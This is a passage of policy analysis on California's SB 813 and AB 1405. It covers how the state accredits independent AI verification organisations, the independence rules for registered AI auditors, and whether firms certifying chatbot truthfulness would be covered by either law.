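California's laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the people who assess AI. SB 813 began as something closer to the licensed private regulators that Evans and colleagues discussed. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an earlier version would have let private bodies certify AI systems and might have protected the developers of certified models in lawsuits. According to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the bill's source was an organisation called Fathom, and the January version would have created a state AI commission. The commission was still in the bill's title in July (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026) but is not in the final law.

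The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. A designated organisation may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. The organisation must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, and the agency can suspend or remove it for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

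The state would therefore act roughly as an accreditation body, approving the assessors and leaving them to assess the AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and the law doesn't oblige any developer to use an approved organisation. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much safer for customers than a legal presumption in the company's favour, but it gives companies less reason to pay for an audit.

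SB 813 doesn't mention truthfulness, but it also doesn't define the "risks" that these organisations assess, so a laboratory could apply with a test of how often medical chatbots state falsehoods. A laboratory that only scored chatbots' answers might not meet the bill's definition of an AI auditor, which covers people who audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But another clause says that organisations needn't audit compliance with state law to register, so the agency will probably have to decide whether such a laboratory qualifies.

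The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may assess the controls that AI systems need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not audit their own work or anyone in whom they have a compromising financial interest. They also may not assign staff to audit a company where those staff held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. Each audit report must list what the auditor couldn't examine, including gaps in access. A similar rule would improve any truthfulness certificate, because customers could learn, for example, that the certifier never saw a real conversation.

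State officials estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called the registry "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and predicted that it would "breed distrust". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) supports part of this objection. It found that the few existing frameworks for AI audits differ in scope, metrics and method. The law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist.

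The objection is a better argument for writing standards than for delaying the registry. Registered auditors have to describe their procedures, and the state will publish the descriptions, so outsiders will at least be able to compare them. But the registry probably won't cover truthfulness certifiers, because it applies only to audits connected with state law. Unless California passes a law on false AI answers, a firm could sell truthfulness certificates there in 2029 without registering or having to follow the independence rules.
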